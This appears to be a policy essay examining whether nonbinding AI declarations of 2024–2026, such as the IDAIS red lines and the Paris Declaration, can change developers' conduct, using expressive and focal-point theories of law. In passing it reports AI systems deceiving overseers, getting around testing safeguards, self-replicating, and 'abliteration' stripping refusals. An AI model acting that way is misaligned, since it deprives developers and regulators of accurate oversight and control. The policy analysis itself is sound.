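# Can Nonbinding International Prohibitions on AI Conduct Change Behavior? Expressive Theories of Law and the Evidence

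## The declarations and the question they raise

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace. The developers that signed promised to disclose what their models can do, support outside testing in suitable cases and build mechanisms for shutting a model down. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, thought the declaration lacked teeth, and noted that it contains no shared limits on risk.

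Expressive theories of law dispute the familiar view behind that complaint, that people obey rules because violators are punished. They hold that a law can change behavior through the message it sends, apart from any penalty, so an unenforceable declaration might still have some effect. AI is a hard case for these theories because the companies and states concerned have much to gain from building powerful systems quickly, and outsiders can rarely see what happens inside a laboratory. The test is whether anyone acts differently because the declaration exists. Signatures can't show this, since a company may sign a promise to do what it was going to do anyway.

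This debate often confuses law, sanctions, soft law and social norms. Laws are rules that a state makes, or that states agree to by treaty, and that create a duty to obey. A sanction is a penalty that an authority sets for breaking a rule, such as a fine or a trade restriction. Laws often carry sanctions, but many treaties bind states without including any penalty. Soft law means written international commitments that states choose not to make legally binding. The governments' commitments in the Paris Declaration are soft law, while the companies' commitments in the same document are voluntary corporate promises. A social norm is a pattern of conduct, usually unwritten, that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches, as with queueing.

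A nonbinding prohibition publicly declares some conduct forbidden but creates no legal duty or penalty. Governments can issue one, and so can scientists who hold no public office. Most soft law on AI consists of promises to do things, such as testing a model or reporting an accident. Promising to test a model for an ability is different from prohibiting that ability. In AI policy, the most serious prohibitions are usually called red lines, meaning limits that an AI system, or its use, must never cross.

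### The scientists' red lines

The clearest prohibitions come from people with no power to enforce them. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five limits, which the signatories describe as a list to extend later:

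- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to copy or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The limit covers exact copies and also new systems that are as capable or more so.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
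- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines.

The wording is stricter than it looks for replication, cyberattacks and deception, because it limits what a system is *able* to do. A developer whose model could copy itself unaided would breach the limit even if the model never did so. A test can therefore reveal a breach before any harm occurs, but a model may gain the forbidden ability as a result of becoming more generally competent. The power-seeking line instead limits a system's actions. The deception line is narrower than its title suggests, since it leaves out ordinary lying to users and covers only what overseers (the developers, evaluators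 and regulators who check a system) need to know about the other four dangers. Words like "substantially", "unduly" and "consistently" make it unclear exactly where several of the lines fall.

Throughout the field, the grammatical subject of these prohibitions is an AI system. But a system cannot sign a statement or answer for a breach, so the addressee, meaning the party whose conduct the rule is supposed to change, has to be someone else. The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, and they asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds.

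IDAIS, which issued the best-known nonbinding prohibition on AI conduct, did not expect the declaration to be enough on its own. It also called for binding multilateral agreements with enforcement mechanisms, and proposed that a country's access to global markets depend on whether its domestic rules pass an international audit. Losing that access would be a heavy sanction.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, of September 2025, took up the demand for enforcement but did not list the conduct to be forbidden. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with limits that are clear, verifiable and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". It named dangers including engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and observed that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively. Omitting a list probably made the appeal easier to sign, but it left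 governments to decide what to forbid, the most contentious part of the job.

The signatories came largely from outside government. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, and the heads of several safety organizations: Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Henry Papadatos of the French group SaferAI is on the list and is also among the civil society supporters of the Paris Declaration, which suggests that someone can want enforceable red lines and still think a softer text is worth supporting.

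### What governments and companies signed

On 21 September 2026, national leaders published their own text on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carried 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries were Norway, Finland (with both its president and its prime minister), Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China was on the list, which remained open to other leaders.

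The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

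That last phrase shows how the leaders' position differs from the one scientists took in Beijing. The scientists said what a system must not do or become, whereas the leaders treated crossing a threshold as a reason to meet. The closest the leaders came to a prohibition was a general demand that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control. One could argue that a model that copies itself without permission, or deceives its testers, has escaped human control and so violates that demand. But a company could easily dispute this, because the leaders did not tie the demand to any particular act.

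The Paris Declaration followed seven weeks later and cites the Call for Control as groundwork. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted the day the declaration was issued, listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and noted that the text was still open to endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, listed nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were new. The Dutch list omitted the civil society groups and Sakana AI, a Tokyo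 company on the Canadian list.

The count had risen by 23 November, when Macron put it at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report from the UN's news service. The Dutch list is still more useful because it gives names. When Stanciuc reported on the declaration on 10 November, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the discussion. The information that a missing signature gives everyone else is a separate and serious problem for texts of this kind.

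Even the wording varied slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification. The difference is small, but it matters because verification is what critics find missing.

The provisions fall under three headings: a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, responsibility for everyone involved in building and using AI, and early warning of serious incidents. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Policy makers promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique that alters a model so it stops refusing dangerous requests, but made no specific commitment to address it.

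How much the promises require depends on their qualifiers. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in a manner consistent with existing practices and arrangements, so a company can keep that promise without changing what it does. All the signatories commit to strict compliance with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognized, so the commitment requires nothing where no such standards exist.

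The shutdown promise is the most concrete item. Developers commit to mechanisms that can halt a model's operations, including during training and internal use, and an engineer could check whether such a mechanism exists and works. The promise is also limited to operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people download and run. It also seems to exclude a model that has copied itself onto someone else's machines, the situation the Beijing statement's first red line was written to prevent.

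Macron later argued, in a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the declaration's principles, allAfrica reported. The Beijing scientists had proposed something similar in 2024. If governments adopted the idea, the declaration would be backed by a sanction and would no longer test whether a declaration can change behavior without one.

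Besides the lack of penalties, CeSIA objects to voluntary principles, which it thinks are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. Its essay *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* (roughly, "Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") predates the Paris Declaration, but the argument applies directly to it. CeSIA, which calls the 2025 appeal for red lines "our" call, takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. That agency draws up safety standards for nuclear power and sends missions to evaluate and inspect. CeSIA thinks a similar body for AI could establish common red lines and verify that developers respect them.

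CeSIA's point about verification deserves more attention than its point about penalties. If the expressive theorists are right, disapproval can deter a laboratory as a fine would, but only if others can tell whether the laboratory has broken its word. A text without penalties might therefore survive CeSIA's criticism, but one that also lacks inspection is harder to defend.

The next text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, came from a summit that the UN and the Barbadian government hosted together in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety bodies, universities and civil groups attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭 [Tan Huiting], 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the Call's main request as more public and private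 investment in building AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of specialized AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Bridgetown thus shifted the emphasis toward who has the means to oversee AI. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted the terms of sale to give small states a "kill switch" that would let them cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. Because the switch would be part of the contract, a buyer could use it without waiting for any international body.

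### Which texts forbid anything

Proposals for AI prohibitions most need an answer on three kinds of conduct: self-replication, deceiving overseers and helping with weapons. The table shows the closest thing to a rule on each in the four texts that discuss frontier models in any detail.

| Text | Self-replication | Deceiving overseers | Help with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Ban, unless humans explicitly approve and assist | Ban on consistently hiding the ability or likelihood of crossing another red line | Ban on substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction |
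| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | No mention | Deceptive behavior appears as a danger, with no specific ban | Engineered pandemics appear as a danger, with no specific ban |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | General demand for human control | Concern about systems that got around testing safeguards | No mention |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Growing autonomy and loss of control, as subjects for evaluation | Misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend), as a subject for evaluation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, as a subject for evaluation |

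Only the scientists forbid all three. The leaders who signed in September and the governments and companies that signed in Paris forbid none of them, and nothing in the reports on the Bridgetown Call suggests that it forbids any of them. Governments have agreed to look for these dangers and tell one another about them, but they have not jointly declared in any of these texts that a system showing them is impermissible.

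States have come closer to restricting AI conduct elsewhere. The biological and chemical weapons conventions, which the Beijing scientists cite, are binding treaties that forbid states to help others acquire such weapons. That duty applies whatever tools a state uses, but neither treaty limits what an AI model may be able to explain to a user. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement sets a limit on the military use of AI, but a model that helped a terrorist design a weapon would not breach it. According to allAfrica, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also backed a ban on autonomous weapons, but that ban would cover only weapons that select their own human targets.

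If Paris signatories start publishing more test results, that will be evidence about promises to test and publish. It will show little about whether declaring that AI systems must not deceive their overseers would change how developers build them, because these declarations so far contain no such prohibition. Evidence on prohibitions has to come from other fields, where people have lived for decades under rules that nobody enforced.

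An enforceable agreement does not appear imminent either. The 2025 appeal called for international red lines to be in operation by the end of 2026, and in early December that goal remains unmet. In Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres was still asking member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua reported that he wanted it developed within a year, which would mean by late 2027. His outline covers shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; transparency; independent oversight; and help for poorer countries. It does not list forbidden conduct. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

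## Law as information about attitudes and risks

The term "expressive theory of law" refers to two different claims, and only one is relevant to whether a declaration can change what AI companies do.

The other kind of expressive theory is a moral claim about what law ought to be. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes defended it in *Expressive Theories of Law: A General Restatement* (2000), arguing that governments, like individuals, should act in ways that express the right attitudes toward people and things of value. On this view, a state that made citizens sit apart by race in its courtrooms would wrong them even if every seat were equally comfortable, because the rule expresses contempt. Adler, in *Expressive theories of law*, took his opponents to hold that official acts can have meanings that bear on whether the acts are morally right. Adler himself thought that meaning has no basic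 moral weight. If the courtroom rule is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason, such as the humiliation people suffer.

The causal claim, that a law's message changes behavior, could be true whoever wins that argument. Cass Sunstein asked in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) how lawmakers might use legal statements to shift social norms. Robert Cooter explained in *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998) why self-interested people might adopt a norm as their own. Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, developed the causal claim in the most detail, from *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) to his book *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). Part of his theory concerns focal points, the outcomes people converge on because each expects the others to pick them. The rest concerns information and best fits a declaration with no penalties.

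McAdams's theory is more modest than its name suggests. His colleague Eric Posner has little patience with loose talk of governments "sending a message". In *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, Posner praised McAdams's book mainly for how carefully it sets out the limits of what such messages can do.

### How a vote could change conduct

McAdams's attitudinal theory has three premises and a conclusion:

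1. People want others to approve of them, and will give something up to avoid disapproval.
2. They are often unsure what others disapprove of.
3. Legislators are more likely to ban something when many people disapprove of it.
4. So when a ban passes, people raise their estimate of how much disapproval they would face, and some of them change their conduct.

The second premise is plausible because people are often wrong about what their neighbors disapprove of, even when they think they know. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where nearly everyone in a group privately rejects a norm but believes that nearly everyone else supports it. *A Theory of Expressive International Law* (Geisinger and Stein, 2007) describes a 1930s study by Richard Schanck of a Methodist church in a community called Elm Hollow. In public, members almost unanimously supported the rules against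 cards, alcohol and tobacco, but they broke them at home. A public vote in such a community could change behavior quickly without changing anyone's mind about the rules, because it would show members that others privately rejected them too.

The third premise requires only that laws correlate with public opinion. Interest groups buy some laws, and a citizen who thought they bought every law would learn nothing about public opinion from a new one. McAdams responds that most people are less suspicious than that, so they can still learn something from a new law.

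Smoking bans are the standard example. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams said that a new ban might reveal that disapproval of smoking is rising and that lawmakers now think smoke is harmful. A nonsmoker who draws these conclusions is more willing to complain, and a smoker who expects complaints is more willing to put the cigarette out, even if neither of them thinks about a fine.

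### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering whether to shorten its tests for deceptive behavior in a new model. It thinks there is an even chance that the governments and customers it deals with would strongly disapprove, so its belief in strong disapproval is 0.5. Governments then sign a declaration against deceptive AI. The developer reckons that they would have signed with probability 0.8 if disapproval were strong and 0.4 if it were weak. Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

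(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67

If governments instead sign this sort of text with probability 0.9 whatever anyone thinks, the calculation becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.90, and the belief that disapproval is strong stays at 0.5. The signatures are more likely than before, but they carry no information. Signatures raise the belief only to the extent that governments are more likely to sign when disapproval is strong than when it is weak. Where that difference exists, a conspicuous refusal to sign lowers the belief.

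A changed belief doesn't always change conduct. Suppose the developer would lose 10 units in customers and recruits under strong disapproval and nothing under weak disapproval, and would save 6 by shortening its tests. Before the declaration, the expected loss from disapproval is 5, so the developer shortens the tests. Afterwards it is about 6.7, so the developer runs them in full. But the declaration would make no difference if the shortcut were worth 20, or if outsiders had only a one-in-two chance of finding out, since the expected loss would then fall to about 3.3. The theory therefore predicts an effect on addressees who were close to indifferent and who expect others to notice what they do. Both conditions are hard to meet when developers are racing to build powerful models in secret.

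The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole put the same idea into a fuller model in *Laws and Norms* (2011). In its simplest form, a person does the right thing when

v + y + μΔ ≥ c

Here v is how much the person cares about complying for its own sake, y is any material reward or avoided penalty, and c is the cost. Δ is the difference between what others infer about the character of people who comply and people who don't, and μ is how much the person minds what others infer. A violator looks very bad when nearly everybody complies, but violating reveals little when hardly anybody does.

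Bénabou and Tirole assume that lawmakers know more about a society's values than any single member does, so people can learn about those values from the laws that lawmakers choose. A nonbinding prohibition carries no penalty (y = 0), so it can change behavior only by changing what people believe about everyone else. People might infer from the missing penalty that governments expect responsible developers to behave without threats, or that governments don't care enough to pay for enforcement.

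### When a ban is evidence of danger

A law can also be evidence that something is dangerous, which gives people a reason to avoid it. Dhammika Dharmapala and McAdams developed this version of the theory in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law* (2003). Under the eighteenth-century theorem, if each member of a group is a little more likely to be right than wrong, and the members judge independently, the majority is much more likely to be right than any one of them. With 101 legislators who each have a 55 percent chance of judging a danger correctly, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. A citizen no better informed than a single legislator should therefore take the vote seriously, even if the bill carries no penalty.

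Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, observed that if the U.S. Food and Drug Administration let companies sell any drug but put a seal on those proved safe and effective, drug approval would still largely work. Patients and doctors would look for the seal. This is encouraging for nonbinding rules, but the seal would be useful only because the agency had examined trials that patients can't assess themselves. The governments that signed the AI declarations of 2026 had no comparable test results to rely on.

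International declarations also fit the theorem badly. If twenty leaders rely on the same scientific report, their signatures carry little more weight than the report. And unlike a legislature's voting record, an open list of signatories doesn't show who was opposed, so readers can't tell whether an absent government judged the danger to be small, disliked the wording or never considered the text.

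The theory works when lawmakers together know more than the people they address. The larger difficulty is that a frontier developer usually knows more about its own model than any head of government does, so it has little to learn from the leaders' Call for Control about how dangerous that model is. A small company that adapts other people's models might learn more. Companies could also inform outsiders by signing. They have a commercial reason to play down risks, so when they sign a text that treats loss of control as something to test for, outsiders might reasonably become more worried. But several of these companies have been warning about such risks for years, so their signatures can't have surprised many people.

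Geisinger and Stein's main example of this kind of learning is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The science was still uncertain in 1986. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1988, and within weeks many American communities began banning products made with the chemicals. Geisinger and Stein think people inferred that the problem must be real if even a reluctant government had ratified. That is plausible, but they accept that the science alone could have changed the minds of people who read about it in the newspapers, and the timing fits both explanations. The protocol was also binding, so signing a nonbinding declaration is weaker evidence that a government is worried, because it commits the country to less.

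McAdams says people can also learn from a law how often others break it. He cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which six Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness rose. McAdams attributes the rise to parents learning from the fine how common lateness was. Rasmusen notes that parents may also have come to see the fine as a price and stopped feeling ashamed. If McAdams is right, a prohibition on AI conduct could also backfire. A developer that sees governments condemning models that deceive their testers may conclude that its competitors' models do it too.

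### What a free signature reveals

Economists usually reserve the word "signal" for an act that is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show, as a demanding degree is harder for a lazy student. Rasmusen points out that McAdams's signals are not of this kind. They can still be informative if they vary with what they are meant to show, as a thermometer reading varies with the temperature. Signatures would therefore have to vary with disapproval, and it is hard to say what would make them do so if signing is no burden.

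Rasmusen also doubts that a law is a good guide to what most people think. A law shows that some group had enough political weight to pass it, but that group may be a determined minority. Advocates have a reason to exaggerate public support for their cause, and other people know this and discount their claims. He treats credibility as a limited stock that a government depletes each time people catch it in a falsehood.

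One of Rasmusen's examples is close to a pure test of a rule without a penalty. Congress had required the president to give it thirty days' notice before trading prisoners, but the law had no provision for enforcement. In May 2014 President Obama exchanged five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, and gave less than a day's notice. He knew exactly what Congress wanted, and he had signed the law himself. Rasmusen supposes that Obama expected more bad publicity from giving notice than from ignoring the law, and knowing that others will disapprove of a violation isn't enough to make someone comply when complying looks worse.

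The Paris Declaration is closer to the uninformative case in the worked example. Its promises are so qualified that a careless company could sign almost as easily as a careful one. Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, which suggests that signing was not quite automatic. But a company might hold back because of legal advice or its relations with the French government. Unless the reason has to do with safety, the signatures are weak evidence of what each company disapproves of.

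Later conduct may be more informative than the signature. Geisinger and Stein (2016) make this argument in *Expressive Law and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, a review of McAdams's book that faults it for neglecting what people learn from seeing others comply. The act forbids discrimination against disabled people in jobs and in places open to the public. Access to public places has improved greatly since 1990, but employment has not, and the unemployment rate for disabled people reached nearly 80 percent. The rules on buildings are precise and specify even the width of doors and the height of examination tables. In employment cases, by contrast, judges argued for years over who counted as disabled, and about 97 percent of plaintiffs lost.

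Passers-by can see from a ramp that a business has complied with the access rules, but they can't see whether it hires fairly. Visibility explains at most part of the difference, because the Justice Department and private lawyers also enforced the access rules much more vigorously. A declaration on AI resembles the employment rules more than the access rules, because its terms are vague and outsiders can't see whether anyone has complied.

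### Is disapproval of AI news?

People learn little from even an honest signature if they already know what it would reveal. Americans' unease about AI is already public knowledge. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent said development was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

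A developer that has read these polls might already assign a probability of 0.95 to disapproval being strong. With the same signing probabilities as in the earlier calculation (0.8 and 0.4), the declaration would raise that to about 0.97, which would change hardly any decisions.

The polls measure attitudes toward AI in general, and a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may have no opinion on whether a laboratory should keep a model that can copy itself. The polls also cover only one country and don't show whether anyone would stop buying from a developer or refuse to work for it. A declaration that named particular acts could turn general unease into disapproval of those acts, which would give people information the polls don't. The scientists' Beijing statement named such acts. The governments' 2026 texts did not, so they mostly repeat what the polls already show.

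### Whose disapproval matters

McAdams writes about what "most people" think. In *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, Janice Nadler, a legal scholar and psychologist, argues instead that people care chiefly about what their own groups think, and that a law changes individual conduct mainly by changing what those groups approve of. In Turkey, where seatbelts are compulsory, believing that "people who are important to me" approve of wearing them predicts whether people do so, but believing that seatbelts save lives does not.

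The same mechanism can block a law's message altogether. Most American parents vaccinate their children, but Nadler points to pockets of refusal among wealthy, educated parents in Malibu and poorer rural parents in the Midwest. These parents know that vaccination is compulsory and that most people favor it, but their own circle approves of refusing, so they learn nothing important to them from the law. Gun control is even less likely to persuade families for whom hunting is a way of life, because they take it as an insult to people like them.

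People sometimes object to a law because it tries to influence them. American cities and states proposed taxes on sugary drinks dozens of times, usually arguing that people should drink less sugar, and voters often resisted what they saw as meddling. Philadelphia's tax passed in 2016 because its supporters dropped the health message. The mayor avoided talking about obesity and presented the tax as a way to pay for preschools, and the council extended it to diet drinks, which undercut any suggestion that it was about health.

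Nadler thinks expressive effects are common in dull matters where people have no strong views and want to do things properly, such as when a small business owner wonders which bylaws a company needs. There must be people like this in AI, such as an engineer at a new company who has to write a testing policy and wants to know what competent developers do. A declaration might well settle the matter for that engineer. It is less likely to sway the head of a leading laboratory, who has thought about the question for years and has billions of dollars at stake.

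If Nadler is right, the signatories' rank matters less than whether the people they address regard them as peers. AI researchers may care more about what Yoshua Bengio or Andrew Yao, who signed the Beijing statement, thinks than about what twenty heads of government think. The scientists' text could then influence laboratories more than the official ones do, even though no state backs it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

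### Do states want esteem?

This theory was first developed to explain people, and it is not obvious that governments want approval for its own sake. Geisinger and Stein argue that they come to want it in roughly the way people do. In their account, states gain from cooperating over long periods, grow attached to the groups in which they cooperate, and end up wanting esteem apart from any material benefit.

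Their model borrows a formula from social psychology, in which the attitude to an act is the sum of b × e over its expected consequences. Here b is how certain the state is of a consequence, from 0 to 100, and e is how much it likes or dislikes that consequence, from −100 to +100. They apply it to a government that is considering detention without trial, with invented numbers:

| What the state believes about other states | Protection from terrorism | Lost civil liberties | Disapproval | Total |
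|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores their views | +2,500 | −1,600 | 0 | +900 |
| Nearly sure they disapprove (95), minds a little (−10) | +2,500 | −1,600 | −950 | −50 |
| Much less sure (30), minds a little (−10) | +2,500 | −1,600 | −300 | +600 |
| Much less sure (30), minds a lot (−50) | +2,500 | −1,600 | −1,500 | −600 |

If the total is positive, the state goes ahead. The second and third rows show the effect a declaration could have by making a norm more certain. The last row describes a state, such as a new democracy, that is so eager for acceptance that even an uncertain norm restrains it.

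In the model, high stakes can also outweigh esteem. A government certain (100) that leading in AI had the maximum value (+100) would start at +10,000. Certain disapproval from states whose opinion it cared about a lot (−50) would subtract only 5,000.

Geisinger and Stein's real-world example is Hungary in the late 1990s. In 1997 an American advocacy group, Mental Disability Rights International, reported that Hungarian institutions were confining patients in cages. Publicity inside Hungary had achieved almost nothing, but after the report drew criticism from abroad, they say, the government passed disability legislation and set up an ombudsman system. They attribute this to Hungary's wish for Western approval. The case is consistent with their theory but is weak evidence for it. Hungary was also applying to join the European Union, so it stood to gain much more than esteem. And the source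 they cite for the new legislation is the 1997 report, which can't have described a reaction to its own publication.

Even powerful states sometimes care what other countries think. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. It cited as evidence the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which bans such executions and which every country except Somalia and the United States had ratified. The treaty did not bind the United States, but the majority gave weight to the country's isolation on the issue. Geisinger and Stein interpret this as both a concern for esteem and an inference from what similar countries believe. The justices treated foreign opinion as confirming a conclusion they had also reached on domestic grounds, so it may have made their decision easier without determining it.

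Sceptics think these effects are smaller than they appear. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that states that seem to obey international norms are just pursuing interests they already had. Oona Hathaway found that ratifying human rights treaties may even be associated with worse abuses, although Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks have disputed how she measured this. Geisinger and Stein themselves expect weaker effects outside democracies. A treaty can work in a democracy by changing the views of voters, who can remove the government. In other states, its effect depends on whether officials care about foreign opinion.

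On their account, a declaration on AI should most influence states that badly want to belong to the group that signed it. The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, did not sign the leaders' Call in September, and neither needs the approval of most of the countries that did.

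## Law as a way to coordinate expectations

A rule can also change the behavior of people who don't care about approval, if each of them needs to know what the others will do. Drivers keep to one side of the road mainly because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same, and they fear a crash more than a fine.

The economist Thomas Schelling described how people form such expectations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City without having arranged it in advance. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. When they had to match a partner's choice, 86 percent chose heads over tails, and 40 percent chose 1 when any positive number was allowed. Nothing in the payoffs favored these answers, but they stood out, and people could guess that they would stand out to the partner too.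 Schelling called such outcomes focal points, and the quality of standing out is usually called salience.

Finding a focal point takes some reasoning about other people. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) describes an experiment in which Judith Mehta and colleagues asked 88 people to name any flower, and 35 percent said rose. Among another 90 people, who earned more if they matched a stranger's answer, 67 percent said rose. Many of them must have thought of another flower first and then realized that a stranger was more likely to say rose.

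An outsider can make an option a focal point just by mentioning it. Schelling imagined a sign in a department store suggesting that people who lose each other meet at the information booth. Two separated shoppers would probably both go there, even if they had never agreed to follow signs and had a low opinion of the management. In an experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, players had three equally good ways to match, and a recommendation from the experimenters raised how often they matched from 40 to 98 percent.

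McAdams thinks a public rule can work like the store's sign. Suppose a government announces that everyone should drive on the left. Each driver hears the announcement, knows that other drivers have heard it too, and so expects them to keep left. Keeping left is then the safest choice, even for a driver who neither respects nor fears the government.

### Two drivers at a crossing

Choosing a side of the road involves no conflict, since nobody minds which side it is. McAdams's theory would matter little if it covered only cases like this, because most disputes that law deals with involve conflict. Suppose two drivers on different roads reach a crossing at the same moment. Each can yield or insist on going first. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

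| | Second driver yields | Second driver insists |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| First driver insists | 3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Each driver should do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. Insisting when the other yields gives a payoff of 3 instead of 1, and yielding when the other insists gives 0 instead of the −2 from a crash. If the other driver insists with probability p, the expected payoff is 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p, from insisting and 1 − p from yielding. These are equal when p is 0.5, so without a signal each driver insists half the time. They then collide in a quarter of their encounters, and each expects a payoff of 0.5.

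Now suppose someone puts up a sign giving the main road priority, and everyone knows that nobody enforces it. The side-road driver expects the other to insist and so yields, and the main-road driver, expecting this, insists. The side-road driver gets 0 and the main-road driver gets 3, and neither could do better by being the only one to ignore the sign. The sign doesn't have to be very convincing, because the side-road driver should yield as soon as the other seems more likely than not to insist.

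The side-road driver gets less than the 0.5 a driver could expect before the sign went up, but obeys anyway because insisting would now probably mean a crash. A driver who uses each kind of road equally often averages 1.5.

The effect disappears if one number changes. Suppose the cars are so sturdy that when both drivers insist, each still gets 0.5. Each driver now does better by insisting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 1 if the other yields and 0.5 instead of 0 if the other insists. Both therefore insist, although both would be better off if both yielded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which each person does better by breaking a rule, whatever the others do. Neither a sign giving one road priority nor a yield sign on both roads would help, because a driver would gain by disobeying even if certain that the other would obey. McAdams accepts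 that such cases may need sanctions, which change the payoffs.

McAdams's historical example of a rule without official enforcement is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police or sheriffs for several hundred years. A plaintiff who won had to gather relatives and enforce the judgment himself. McAdams suggests that a ruling worked like a priority sign in traffic, because both sides then expected the winner to fight for the judgment and the loser to back down. But a loser who ignored the court risked facing armed men, and no comparable threat backs an international declaration on AI.

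### Testing the theory with a spinner, a cat and a contract

Real laws usually combine publicity, penalties and public respect, so it is hard to tell from everyday compliance how much salience alone affects behavior. McAdams and Nadler tried to isolate its effect in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003; final version 2005). They recruited 103 undergraduates, eight of whom served as "leaders" while the rest played a version of the crossing game for real money. If both players yielded, each earned $1. If only one insisted, that player earned $2 and the other earned nothing. If both insisted, each lost $1. Students played about nine rounds, each time against a different, anonymous opponent.

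Some groups received no message. In others, a spinner pointed before each round to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. In the rest, a leader wrote the message on a blackboard. The experimenters chose some leaders by lot and others by their scores on a quiz about a recent election, and secretly gave them all the same sequence of messages that the spinner had produced. They told the players they could ignore the message.

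| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lot | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

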